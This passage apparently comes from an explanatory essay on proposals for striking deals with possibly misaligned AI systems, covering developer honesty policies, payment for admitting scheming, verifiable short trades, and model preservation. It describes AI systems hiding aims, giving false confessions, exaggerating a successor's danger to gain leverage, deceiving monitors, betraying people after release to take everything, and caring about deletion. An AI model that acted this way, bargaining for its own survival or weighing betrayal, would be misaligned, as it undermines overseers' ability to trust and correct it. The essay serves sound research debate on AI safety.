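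Finnveden proposes that developers publish a policy stating when they intend to be honest with their systems. The policy could still allow some tests that use false information. According to *Being honest with AIs*, a developer could tell a system that some of what it has seen on certain topics is false, without saying which parts. Finnveden would no longer call this deception, and the system's uncertainty would still give the developer most of the benefit of deceiving it. Redwood Research suggests a marker that only the developer can insert into a prompt, and a rule that the developer never lies where the marker appears. The system could then tell real offers from tests, as long as the developer never broke the rule.

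Developers could also promise to compensate a system if they later learn that it acted against its own interests for their benefit. The compensation would probably need a cap, according to a comment on *Being honest with AIs*. If a system gave up an 80 per cent chance of taking over the world, for example, no company could pay it what that chance was worth.

Negotiating is riskier for the system than for people. If it admits that it has been scheming and the talks then fail, the developer keeps the information and the system usually forgets the conversation. Redwood Research therefore wants developers to promise compensation for the admission itself. It also expects public concern for the welfare of AI systems to make promises more believable. People who think they owe a system cooperation for its own sake have a reason to compensate it even after it stops being useful.

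Short deals avoid many of these problems. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. For example, a system could report a security flaw and receive payment once engineers confirm the flaw. Information about a system's hidden aims is harder to trade this way because people may need years to verify it.

### False confessions and exaggerated threats

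Paying AI systems to reveal bad aims gives harmless systems a reason to claim they have them. A system might also accept a deal and then fail to carry it out in other conversations, because it doesn't remember the deal or behaves differently there. Redwood Research would pay only systems that really were scheming and could help. It hopes that training a system on documents about the deal will make the system remember it.

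A reader on Redwood Research's site suggests that an early system could exaggerate the danger from its successor to get better terms and make the developer stop work unnecessarily. The successor may not exist yet, so people would have little to check the warning against.

The best protection is to reward things that a liar couldn't supply. Any system can describe a dangerous successor, but a working demonstration of hidden reasoning, or a real flaw in the developer's security, is valuable whatever the system's motives. However, a demonstration that a system can deceive its monitors doesn't prove that it wanted to, and a system may reveal two flaws and hide a third. Delaying the reward helps with the hidden flaw, because the reward could be cancelled if a later investigation found it.

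### No reason to expect gratitude

Programs that read each other's code can cooperate in a single round, but each does so because the other's move depends on its own. An AI system that wants only to advance its goals has no such reason to cooperate with people who have already released it and can't take the release back. This weakens the hope some people have that a very capable AI system would spare humanity because sophisticated agents cooperate with each other.

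Suppose people release an AI system in the hope that it will leave them half of everything. If released, a loyal system gets half and a traitor gets everything. A system therefore gains more by being loyal only if people would release a traitor less than half as often as a loyal system. Gauthier's argument has the same requirement. People who merely guess, and release any system that seems to have an even chance of being loyal, will release both kinds equally often, so a system that works this out will betray them and leave them nothing.

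To meet the requirement, people would need to be able to tell what the system will intend in the future, even if it deliberately hides this. People who could do this could probably build a system that already wanted to help them, and would have little need for the deal.

This is a strong objection to relying on mercy after a takeover, but a weaker one to the 2025 proposal, which deals with systems that can't take over and has people hold back payment until they have checked. A selfish system can accept those terms. Salib and Goldstein don't rely on gratitude either, since their systems trade because they benefit from it. But neither plan protects people from a system that can win while losing little and has no use for them, and Salib and Goldstein accept that no cooperation is possible with a system of unlimited power.

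### First steps

The evidence that trade discourages violence comes from human societies. Salib and Goldstein cite a study showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Both studies support the idea, but in neither did one side expect to become overwhelmingly stronger than the other.

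AI systems may also need to get better at bargaining before contract rights are much use to them. Salib and Goldstein compare today's systems to children, who can legally cancel their contracts, and mention a customer who talked a shop's chatbot into an 80 per cent discount on an £8,000 order.

Stastny and his co-authors called their proposal "just an idea" in 2025. They wanted someone to set up the foundation soon, partly so that later models would learn about it from their training data. They also wanted researchers to try deals with existing models and honour them, since a record of kept promises would lead later systems to assign a higher value to c.

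A more modest arrangement is to give an AI system a way to object, as researchers did with a model in a 2025 experiment. The system then has an alternative to obeying or resisting in secret, and it doesn't have to trust that it will receive a payment that may be years away. It still has to believe that people won't use the objection against it.

Developers' commitments to preserve retired models affect the horizon more directly, because deleting a model rules out any later round. People could run a stored model again, examine it with better tools, and pay it if it had cooperated. But storing a model doesn't commit anyone to running or paying it, so a system that cares only about being active gains little unless someone also promises to run it again.
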